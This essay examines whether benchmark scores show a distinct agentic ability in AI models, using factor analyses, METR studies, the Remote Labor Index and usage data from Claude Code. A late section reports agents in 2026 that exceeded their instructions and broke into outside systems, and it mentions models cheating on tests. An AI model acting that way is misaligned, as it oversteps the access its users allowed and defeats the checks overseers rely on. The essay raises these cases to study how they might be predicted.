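The two tests then correlate 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76. But a single factor with a loading of 0.87 on both tests would produce the same correlation. Tests that don't require agency can help distinguish these two explanations. Examples are a trivia quiz with a loading of 0.8 on G and a science quiz with a loading of 0.7 on G, both with no loading on A.

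If a single factor explained the correlations among all four tests, splitting the tests into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations would give the same product for every split. Pairing the game with trivia (0.64) and shopping with science (0.49) gives 0.31. Pairing the game with shopping (0.76) and trivia with science (0.56) gives 0.43. The products differ, so one factor isn't enough to explain the correlations.

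Principal component analysis looks similar but has no error term. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, then repeats this for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For the game and the shopping site, the first component captures 88% of the variance. General ability accounts for about 56% of the variance, and the rest of the 88% comes from agency and error. A large first component therefore overstates how much of the variance one ability explains.

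Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep, because even unrelated scores correlate a little by chance. In parallel analysis, they generate many random datasets with the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep a factor only if it is larger than its counterpart in nearly all of them. They usually measure size in benchmarks' worth of variance, so with twelve benchmarks the sizes of all the components add up to 12.

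Item response models replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve, since no score can go below 0% or above 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple version for whole benchmarks:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. On their scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 1.77 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts 50% for GPT-4o and 85% for GPT-5. This makes it possible to compare models that took different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

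This method assumes a single dimension, so it can't show that there is only one. Ho and colleagues say that a single number doesn't really capture what models can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. Still, it predicts most scores fairly well, and their capability estimates also track METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85), which come from long agentic tasks. The prediction errors suggest some specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images.

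### Early studies and the problem of model size

Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 language models, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, perhaps because the sample was so small. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 language models and began with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben also uses, but they couldn't get its categories to fit. They found instead a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Neither study included agentic benchmarks.

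Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a general factor might partly reflect size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as sarcasm, logic and keeping track of shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size would predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the agreement remained.

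Kearns then fitted a model in which size influences the factors and scores follow S-shaped curves. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He concludes that the general factor was an illusory proxy for size. But the S-shaped curves seem to have broken up the dominant factor, because the split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when he fitted them without size. All three new factors also rise with size, so they presumably correlate with one another, and a general factor could still underlie them.

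Scores on the three factors begin to rise at different model sizes, the first even in fairly small models and the third mostly in the largest. Kearns interprets the factors as different capabilities, with the third covering tasks that require several steps of reasoning. They might also partly reflect difficulty. If an easy test and a hard test measure the same ability, weak models may differ only on the easy test because they all fail the hard one, while strong models differ only on the hard test because they all pass the easy one. The two tests then correlate less than they should, and the analysis may add a factor that mainly separates hard tests from easy ones.

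Something similar could happen with agentic benchmarks, which are often newer and harder than question sets. A factor on which all the agentic benchmarks load highly would be more convincing evidence of a separate agentic dimension if equally hard question sets had low loadings on it.

### An agentic dimension, or a Claude dimension?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis that does include agentic benchmarks. The first component holds about half the variance and gives positive weight to all the benchmarks that matter most to it. The second is borderline by parallel analysis, and these are its largest weights:

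| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Vision | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The second component looks like agentic skill, except that better results in vision and mathematics lower a model's score on it. But the five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, which is why it is called "Claudiness", and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Because this component is uncorrelated with the first, a model can score low on it without being a poor agent. GPT-5's low score means that it does less well on these agentic tasks, relative to vision and mathematics, than its overall level would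 suggest.

Two agentic benchmarks, BALROG and SWE-bench Verified, have some of the largest weights on the first component but not on the second. If the second component measured agency, we would expect them to have large weights there too. The second component may have more to do with operating computers and office software.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own training, but developers train all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't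 become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

If the contingent explanation is right, agentic skill could be a separate ability that hardly shows up as a separate factor, because the same companies happen to train for both it and everything else. Testing this would require finding cases where a company trained for one and not the other.

Missing data is another reason for caution. Most models have no score on most benchmarks, and component analysis requires a complete table. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. If a Claude model has no OSWorld score, the models most similar to it may well be other Claude models, so the filled-in score will make it look more like them. This could strengthen a Claude component, though it isn't clear by how much.

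### Why structure and prediction gave different answers

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tests the question more directly and avoids filled-in scores. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds before saving a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Each entry is a model at a particular reasoning setting. Of the 421 entries with scores on enough benchmarks, only 96 had scores on all twelve, and the main results come from these.

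Four of the twelve benchmarks represent paid or agentic work, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, tau²-bench, its newer relative tau³-Banking, and GDPval, which compares the quality of professional work. If these four measure something the other eight don't, they should form a separate factor.

Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so the agentic benchmarks did not form a dimension of their own. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks in 156 models. Their data come from the same company's leaderboard, so this support is only partly independent.

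Newer models generally do better on every benchmark, so Zhu also adjusted for release date. If the typical score in June is 55% and a model released in June scores 60%, the adjustment keeps only the 5-point difference. Release date accounted for about half of the differences on the dominant factor. After the adjustment, the economic benchmarks still formed no separate factor. The dominant factor's share of the common variance, calculated with three factors in the model, fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for that 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so these data are too imprecise to show how much of the general factor is a trend over time.

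Zhu also looked at the three-factor solution, although the rule didn't support keeping three. Here the economic benchmarks did come together after the date adjustment:

| Benchmark | Main content | Loading on the "agentic" factor |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line jobs | 1.01 |
| GDPval | Professional work | 0.84 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Difficult command-line jobs | 0.82 |
| AA-Omniscience | Broad knowledge, with a penalty for made-up answers | 0.69 |
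| Tau³-Banking | Customer service | 0.54 |
| Tau²-bench | Customer service | 0.50 |

Loadings can exceed 1 here because the factors are correlated. A knowledge test has a higher loading on this factor than either customer service benchmark, which weakens the case for calling the factor agency. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval for tau²-bench that runs from 0.10 to 0.78.

In the other main test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven, using either their plain average or scores on three factors. The three factors predicted the economic benchmarks better, explaining 81% of the variance in their scores, where the average already explained 77%. They reduced the mean squared error on standardised scores by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055).

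The gain depends on the choice of method. These results come from linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. With tree-based methods, which predict by repeatedly dividing the models into groups, the three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. This reversal isn't strong evidence against the gain, because the tree methods were less accurate to begin with and 96 models don't leave many in each group.

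According to Zhu, several factors can predict better than one even though the data support only one, because the two tests have different criteria. A factor counts only if it is larger than random data would produce, but the prediction test requires only a small but reliable improvement in accuracy. On the unadjusted scores, the second component had a size of 0.91, below the required 1.57.

Zhu adds that 96 models is a small sample for the first test. But a second component of size 0.91 would still fail with more models, because even with unlimited random data, every component has a size of 1. The obstacle is the dominant component, whose size of 9.53 leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have needed almost two thirds of that to pass.

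A hypothetical example shows how strict this is. Suppose all twelve benchmarks load 0.85 on general ability, and four of them also load 0.5 on agency. The agentic benchmarks would correlate at 0.97 with each other and at 0.72 with the rest, about as clear a separation as one could expect. Yet the second component would be only 0.76 in size, and parallel analysis would discard it no matter how many models were included. If the loadings on general ability were 0.7 instead, as they might be after a date adjustment, the size would be 0.99, still slightly too small to keep.

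Failing this test is therefore weak evidence against an agency factor. The plain correlations are more informative. Zhu reports that the economic benchmarks correlate almost as strongly with the academic ones as with one another. A large agency factor would have made the correlations among the economic benchmarks clearly stronger, so any agency factor in these data is probably small.

The better predictions don't establish an agency factor either, because the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048). The scores evidently contain more than one dimension, but there is no evidence linking the extra dimensions to agency in particular. Part of the gain could also come from better weights. A plain average gives a noisy benchmark as much weight as a precise one, so a well-weighted sum could predict scores better even if all the benchmarks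 measured a single ability.

Zhu's first factor can't replace that well-weighted sum. Used alone, it explained only 11% of the variance in the economic scores, while the plain average explained 77%. If the factor were simply general ability, the two figures should have been close.

Zhu mentions, but did not run, a sharper test that hides all four economic benchmarks at once. In the test Zhu ran, Terminal-Bench scores could help predict GDPval scores. With all four hidden, one could check whether models that score above their prediction on one benchmark also do so on the other three. One could do a similar check with PACE's prediction errors.

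### What does naming an axis prove?

A September 2026 extension of Epoch's index has an axis called "Agentic Capabilities". The extension is an item response model with four abilities for each test-taker instead of one, and its test-takers include groups of people as well as AI models. The other axes are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, and older question-answering tests. Each axis takes its name from the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it. For the agentic axis, these are GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro.

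The table of scores behind this statistical model is only 6% full, and the scores alone didn't determine the axes, so repeated runs produced two different sets. The model's builders then assumed that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis, and that each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the last. With both assumptions added, all the runs agreed on the axes.

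Four of the ten runs fit the scores as well as the other six, but placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis and put 18 older or smaller models at different positions on it. In those six runs, the best AI models had just reached the level of a skilled generalist by the end of August 2026, while in the other four they were about to overtake every human group.

The four axes predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. But some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for models, and others are the reverse, so a single axis was bound to do badly once people were included. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that agency is a separate dimension among models.

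The model also allows a strong ability to make up for a weak one. This assumption is questionable for agentic tasks, since a good plan is no use to an agent that can't read the screen. A version of the model that required all the abilities at once failed to reach a stable solution.

Even with perfect data, the name of an axis would involve a choice. The four tests from the beginning of this section illustrate this. These two sets of loadings produce exactly the same correlations, apart from rounding:

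| Test | General ability | Agency | or | General ability | Quiz skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text game | 0.80 | 0.40 | | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Shopping site | 0.70 | 0.50 | | 0.86 | −0.08 |
| Trivia quiz | 0.80 | 0 | | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Science quiz | 0.70 | 0 | | 0.61 | 0.35 |

On the left, the game and the shopping site share an ability that the quizzes don't need. On the right, the quizzes share an ability that the game and the shopping site hardly need, and neither ability corresponds to agency. Testing more models would never decide between these descriptions. Software picks one by a rule, such as preferring loadings close to zero, and people then name the abilities in it.

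The three benchmarks that define the agentic axis may share something other than agency, such as coding skill, long outputs or similar release dates, and any of these could also produce such an axis. One of the three, SWE-Bench Pro, has many broken tasks.

A better approach is confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers state the structure first and then test it. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used it to compare six possible structures, based on more than 4,000 models' individual answers from six benchmarks, none of them agentic. They preferred the structure with a general factor behind every question and a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor was strongly related to model size.

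They then randomly reassigned the questions to benchmarks and fitted the structures again. The more flexible structures still fitted well even though the groups no longer meant anything, so a good fit doesn't prove that the labels are right.

The same check would be easy to run for agency. There are 495 ways to choose four benchmarks out of twelve. If many of those sets form as good a factor as the four agentic ones, the agentic label adds nothing. To claim that agency is a trait, researchers would also need a factor that several agentic benchmarks share. *AI Cartography* uses a separate factor for each benchmark, which could show what is specific to Terminal-Bench but not what it has in common with a shopping test.

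Hardy and colleagues also show how training can create a separate dimension. Their instruction-following factor didn't grow with model size, but it was much higher in models trained to use a chat format. Those models tended to be lower on a factor for a kind of informal reasoning. An agentic factor could arise in the same way if some companies train on long tasks and others don't. This difference between models would be real and useful to know about, but it might reflect what companies have trained for rather than a general tendency to pursue goals.

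### Related models and missing scores

Factor analysis treats each model as an independent case, but many entries on the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues used are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models. The researchers call this pseudo-replication, and it makes results look more precise than they are.

A standard formula gives an idea of the loss. If models come in families of size m, and scores within a family correlate at r, then n models provide about as much information about an average as

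n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

unrelated ones. With 96 models in families of four and a correlation of 0.6, that is 96 / 2.8 ≈ 34. These values of m and r are guesses, but the number of independent models on any leaderboard is surely well below the number of entries. Zhu repeated the prediction test with one entry for each of 89 base models and got nearly the same gain. This deals with duplicate settings of one model but not with successive models from the same company.

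Near-copies of a model can also create factors. If a popular model happens to be good at coding and bad at trivia, and people upload a hundred variants of it, the analysis will produce a dimension that separates coding from trivia. It counts the variants as a hundred separate pieces of evidence, although they all inherited the pattern from one model. The simplest remedy is to keep only one model from each family, but that leaves fewer models to analyze.

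Requiring complete scores reduces the sample further. Three of Zhu's four economic benchmarks are so new that they had results for only 112 to 121 models. Models with complete scores are mostly those that someone recently considered worth testing, so the results may not apply to other models. Kearns doubts whether language models form a stable population, since companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and each generation differs greatly from the last.

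The other main limit is that all these studies compare models with each other, which larger samples wouldn't change. Agentic skill and knowledge could be correlated across models even if training a model in one didn't improve the other. Fast typists, for example, often make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more. To test this, researchers could take several base models, train one copy of each on long tasks and another on factual questions, and run both copies through the whole battery. If training on some agentic tasks raised scores on quite different agentic tasks but not on the factual quizzes, that would be better evidence for a separate trait than any factor found in leaderboard scores.

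### When can people and models share a scale?

The four-axis model places people and AI models on the same agentic scale. This makes sense only if the tests relate to the ability in the same way for both groups. At a minimum, tasks that are harder for people should generally be harder for AI models too. Suppose people solve 90% of a set of visual puzzles and 20% of a set of science questions, and an AI model does the reverse. On a single scale, the puzzles would have to be both easier and harder than the questions.

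Haznitrama and colleagues checked this for three tests that psychologists use with people, which involve completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. They compared which versions of the tests were harder for people and which were harder for ten AI models. The order of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro was about as close to the human order as people's orders are to each other. For the other eight models, the correlation with the human order was near zero or negative. The human sample was small, with 11 people for two of the tests.

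In the box search, people scored 0.88 on the hard image version without a record of their moves and were nearly perfect with one. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on that version. In one comparison, GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the image, although the text contained no new information. People mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, while models had trouble using the information they were given. A person and a model with the same score could therefore have very different weaknesses, and the score would be a poor guide to how either would do on another task.

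Researchers can still use human results as a reference point for a benchmark without assuming that humans and agents share a trait. For example, they can report that an agent completes more of a set of office tasks than a typical employee does. To claim that the agent has as much agency as the employee, they would need to show that the same tasks are hard for both, and that this also holds for tasks outside the set. The human side of the four-axis model's agentic scale comes from only a handful of measurements, too few to check either condition.

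## Do scores predict what agents do outside the test?

Evidence that high scorers do valuable work isn't evidence that they persist or take the initiative, because a benchmark could predict one without predicting the other. Suppose one agent writes a good program but stops five times to ask its user what to do next, while another works alone all night and delivers something nobody can use. The first agent has done more useful work, but the second has shown more agency, at least by definitions that emphasise acting without help.

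### Would maintainers accept the patches?

SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as a success if it passes the tests. A software project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

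Maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. To adjust for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't claim they couldn't write acceptable patches.

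A score can be too high for every model and still rank the models correctly. Checking this would require correlating scores with merge rates across models. METR compares their levels and trends but doesn't report a correlation. Five models would be too few to settle the question, and part of any correlation would be built in. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, so a model with a low pass rate couldn't have a high merge rate. That assumption seems reasonable, since a check covering 27 problems found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

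The maintainers also saw only finished patches, so they could judge the quality of the code but couldn't tell whether the agent had tried several approaches or stopped at the first one that passed.

### Developers with and without AI

A patch that is good enough to merge may still not save developers time. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers to test whether AI made them faster. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. This surprised METR, partly because the leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems by themselves.

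METR (2026) reported a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. For the ten who had been in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she keeps out four of every five tasks where AI helps, the trial includes one such task for every five where it doesn't, and the estimated saving is only 50% / 6 ≈ 8%. METR thinks AI probably speeds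 developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

The trials present benchmark scores alongside an outcome but don't correlate the two. They compare working with AI to working without it, so they can't show whether a model with a higher score saves more time. They also measure the developer and the tool together, so a model that only answers questions well could save a lot of time without showing any agency.

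### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether agents can do a whole job. Its 240 projects come from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

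The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* presents results from July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of the 240 projects (15.8%), its Opus 4.8 on 20 (8.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 15 (6.3%). When the index came out less than a year earlier, the best agent succeeded on 6 (2.5%). Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably too large to be luck, but Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be.

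Some of the improvement since the launch may come from the harness. The newest models worked with a second agent that criticised their drafts, and the Center for AI Safety says this improved results. They also had a budget of $50 per project, compared with $30 at the launch. Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run.

The index is still a benchmark, since no client receives the work. One could test whether scores on cheaper benchmarks predict scores on it, but the Center for AI Safety doesn't report this. The rank correlation of 0.90 that it does report is between an automated judge and human evaluators grading work on the same projects. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the evaluators, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as they did.

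In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index and two similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. They don't base this forecast on a measured correlation, and they add that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index also leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, so an agent never has to notice that a client has changed their mind, or to suggest something better than the brief asks for.

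METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the index and found that success rates didn't fall as projects got longer. Transcribing music can be quick for a professional but is beyond current models, while models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Models succeeded so rarely that a moderate trend would be hard to detect, but the result is a reason for caution about using task length as a general measure of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using it to measure goal complexity.

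### Research without a known answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more room to decide what to do than freelance projects, which come with a brief that says what the client wants. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting changes in tabular data. For each question, it had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, as well as computing power for experiments, to produce a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference.

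The original researchers then reviewed the two papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach, but their complaints were about basic problems such as conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had done all the engineering without help. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

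The logs also contain evidence about agency. When four rented machines kept crashing in one run, the agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. In the other run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. When the AI reviewers they consulted kept finding serious faults, the agents mostly added caveats.

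So the agents persisted with technical obstacles but not with the research question, and a single persistence score would hide this difference. It is less clear whether they could have done better by trying harder. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the failures reflect a lack of creativity, poor judgment or getting stuck on an early idea. Everitt's formula requires an estimate of what the agents could have achieved with the unused money and time, and nobody has such an estimate for an open research question.

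When run in OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so the failures weren't peculiar to one model or one harness. But two papers and two models are too few to establish a correlation with benchmark scores. Kirgis and colleagues compare their results with studies in which agents beat human experts at research tasks with a fixed metric. The contrast suggests that success on such tasks doesn't carry over to open questions, though a larger study might still find that the models with the best scores do the least bad research.

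### How long agents work alone

Companies that run agents can directly observe how much the agents do without help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. One measure is turn length, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed, but the longest turns have become longer. The 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled.

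The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that greater capability isn't the only cause, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. This is plausible, but the curve is a seven-day average, which would smooth out a jump, as would users taking a while to try a new model on longer jobs. Anthropic also mentions Claude Opus 4.5's METR time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that it isn't directly comparable with running time.

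Each of the usual measures is also hard to interpret as a measure of agency:

- *Running time.* A model that works faster has shorter turns. A model in a loop has longer ones.
- *Interruptions.* Users may interrupt because the agent is doing badly, but also because it is doing too much. In 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic examined, the reason was that Claude was slow, hanging or excessive.
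- *Requests for clarification.* Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This lowers its running time, but asking about an ambiguous goal can be the best way to reach it.

A definition of agency has to specify whether asking a question counts for or against the agent. Every question counts against it if agency means independence from oversight, but a well-timed question should count in its favour if agency means pursuing a given goal effectively.

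### The same model with a different user

Even if these measures had clear meanings, they would still depend heavily on who is using the agent and how much that person trusts it. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The same model would therefore seem more autonomous with experienced users if judged by approvals, and less autonomous if judged by interruptions.

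How much an agent does also depends on the user's expertise. In the roughly 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a novice's prompt typically sets off about five actions by Claude, and an expert's about twelve. Part of the difference arises because experts bring different tasks. After adjustment for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, the number of actions still rises by 9% for each step on a five-level scale of expertise. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions from similar models (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41).

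Even persistence after a setback, which scores should predict under the candidate network for agency, depends on the user, because an agent can't recover from a mistake once the user has ended the session. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with novices failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of those with other users.

Product design also affects how autonomous an agent appears. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, so an agent that keeps stopping may just be following its settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents, puts browser agents at levels 4 and 5 of a five-level autonomy scale, with few opportunities for the user to step in. Many business platforms operate at levels 1 and 2 while a person designs an agent, but the finished agent runs at levels 3 to 5. Moving a model to a different product could change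 apparent autonomy more than switching to a better model.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research runs in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours without asking for permission. Nobody was there to stop them, and they received only fixed messages from another agent, for example to resume after reaching a usage limit. The runs show that agents can work this long without human help, but not how often they would have asked for permission if a person had been available.

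Researchers could correct for some of this by treating the user as part of the measurement. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) divides the number of steps each user takes by the number the agent takes, so a user who takes 6 steps while the agent takes 60 has a ratio of 0.1. If the same people worked with several agents on similar tasks, researchers could subtract each person's usual ratio and see what difference remains between the agents.

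### Agents that exceed their instructions

In several incidents in 2026, agents went beyond what anyone had asked of them, and some broke into the systems of outside organisations. These incidents alone can't show whether agency scores predict such conduct, even if the agents involved had high scores. A test would also require scores from before the incidents and data on agents that had the same opportunity but stayed within their instructions.

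*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that an agent that works across several applications and makes more decisions by itself has more chances to go beyond the user's request. If one agent broke out of its limits in 4 of 10,000 runs with internet access and another did so in none of 100, the second agent's clean record would be almost no evidence that it is safer, since even at the first agent's rate the expected number of cases in 100 runs is only 0.04.

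A score that predicted break-ins might also be measuring the skill to carry them out. Breaking into a system takes both the ability and a tendency to use it without permission, and most agentic benchmarks measure something closer to ability. How often a model cheats on tests looks like a more direct predictor. But METR thinks that prompts affect this rate, so researchers would first have to show that models that cheat more under one set of prompts also cheat more under others.

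### Comparing models of the same date

It would be easy to find a high correlation between benchmark scores and how long agents run in practice, since both have risen. Over the same months, users got used to agents, the products improved and people gave them more ambitious work. Here is an invented example with two models released in each of four quarters, where the minutes are how long the agent typically works before its user steps in:

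| Quarter | Lower scorer | Higher scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points, 12 minutes | 24 points, 10 minutes |
| 2 | 40 points, 22 minutes | 44 points, 20 minutes |
| 3 | 60 points, 32 minutes | 64 points, 30 minutes |
| 4 | 80 points, 42 minutes | 84 points, 40 minutes |

Across all eight models, scores correlate at 0.98 with the number of minutes a model works alone. But in every quarter the higher-scoring model works alone for less time, so someone who relied on that correlation to choose between two models from the same quarter would pick the wrong one each time.

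METR's patch reviews contain a small real comparison of this kind for useful work. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out within two months of each other, too close together for a trend over time to hide a difference between them. GPT-5's patches passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, a difference that mattered to the maintainers and that the tests missed.

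A similar study of agency would give models from the same quarter the same harness and permissions, and assign them at random to users and tasks without telling users which model they have. Otherwise, users who had seen a leaderboard might trust the top model more and leave it alone for longer. Its score would then predict its running time because the score changed how people treated it. Psychologists call this criterion contamination, and the classic example is a teacher who rates pupils after seeing their test results. The researchers could then record the behavior in the network, such as whether an agent tries again after a failed command and how many useful steps it takes without being asked.

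The main difficulty, as with correlations between benchmarks, is the small number of models. More users would make the measurement of each model more precise but wouldn't add models. The researchers could instead repeat the study every quarter, compare models only within the same quarter, and combine the results. This would gradually add models while still keeping the general rise in scores over time from affecting the comparisons.
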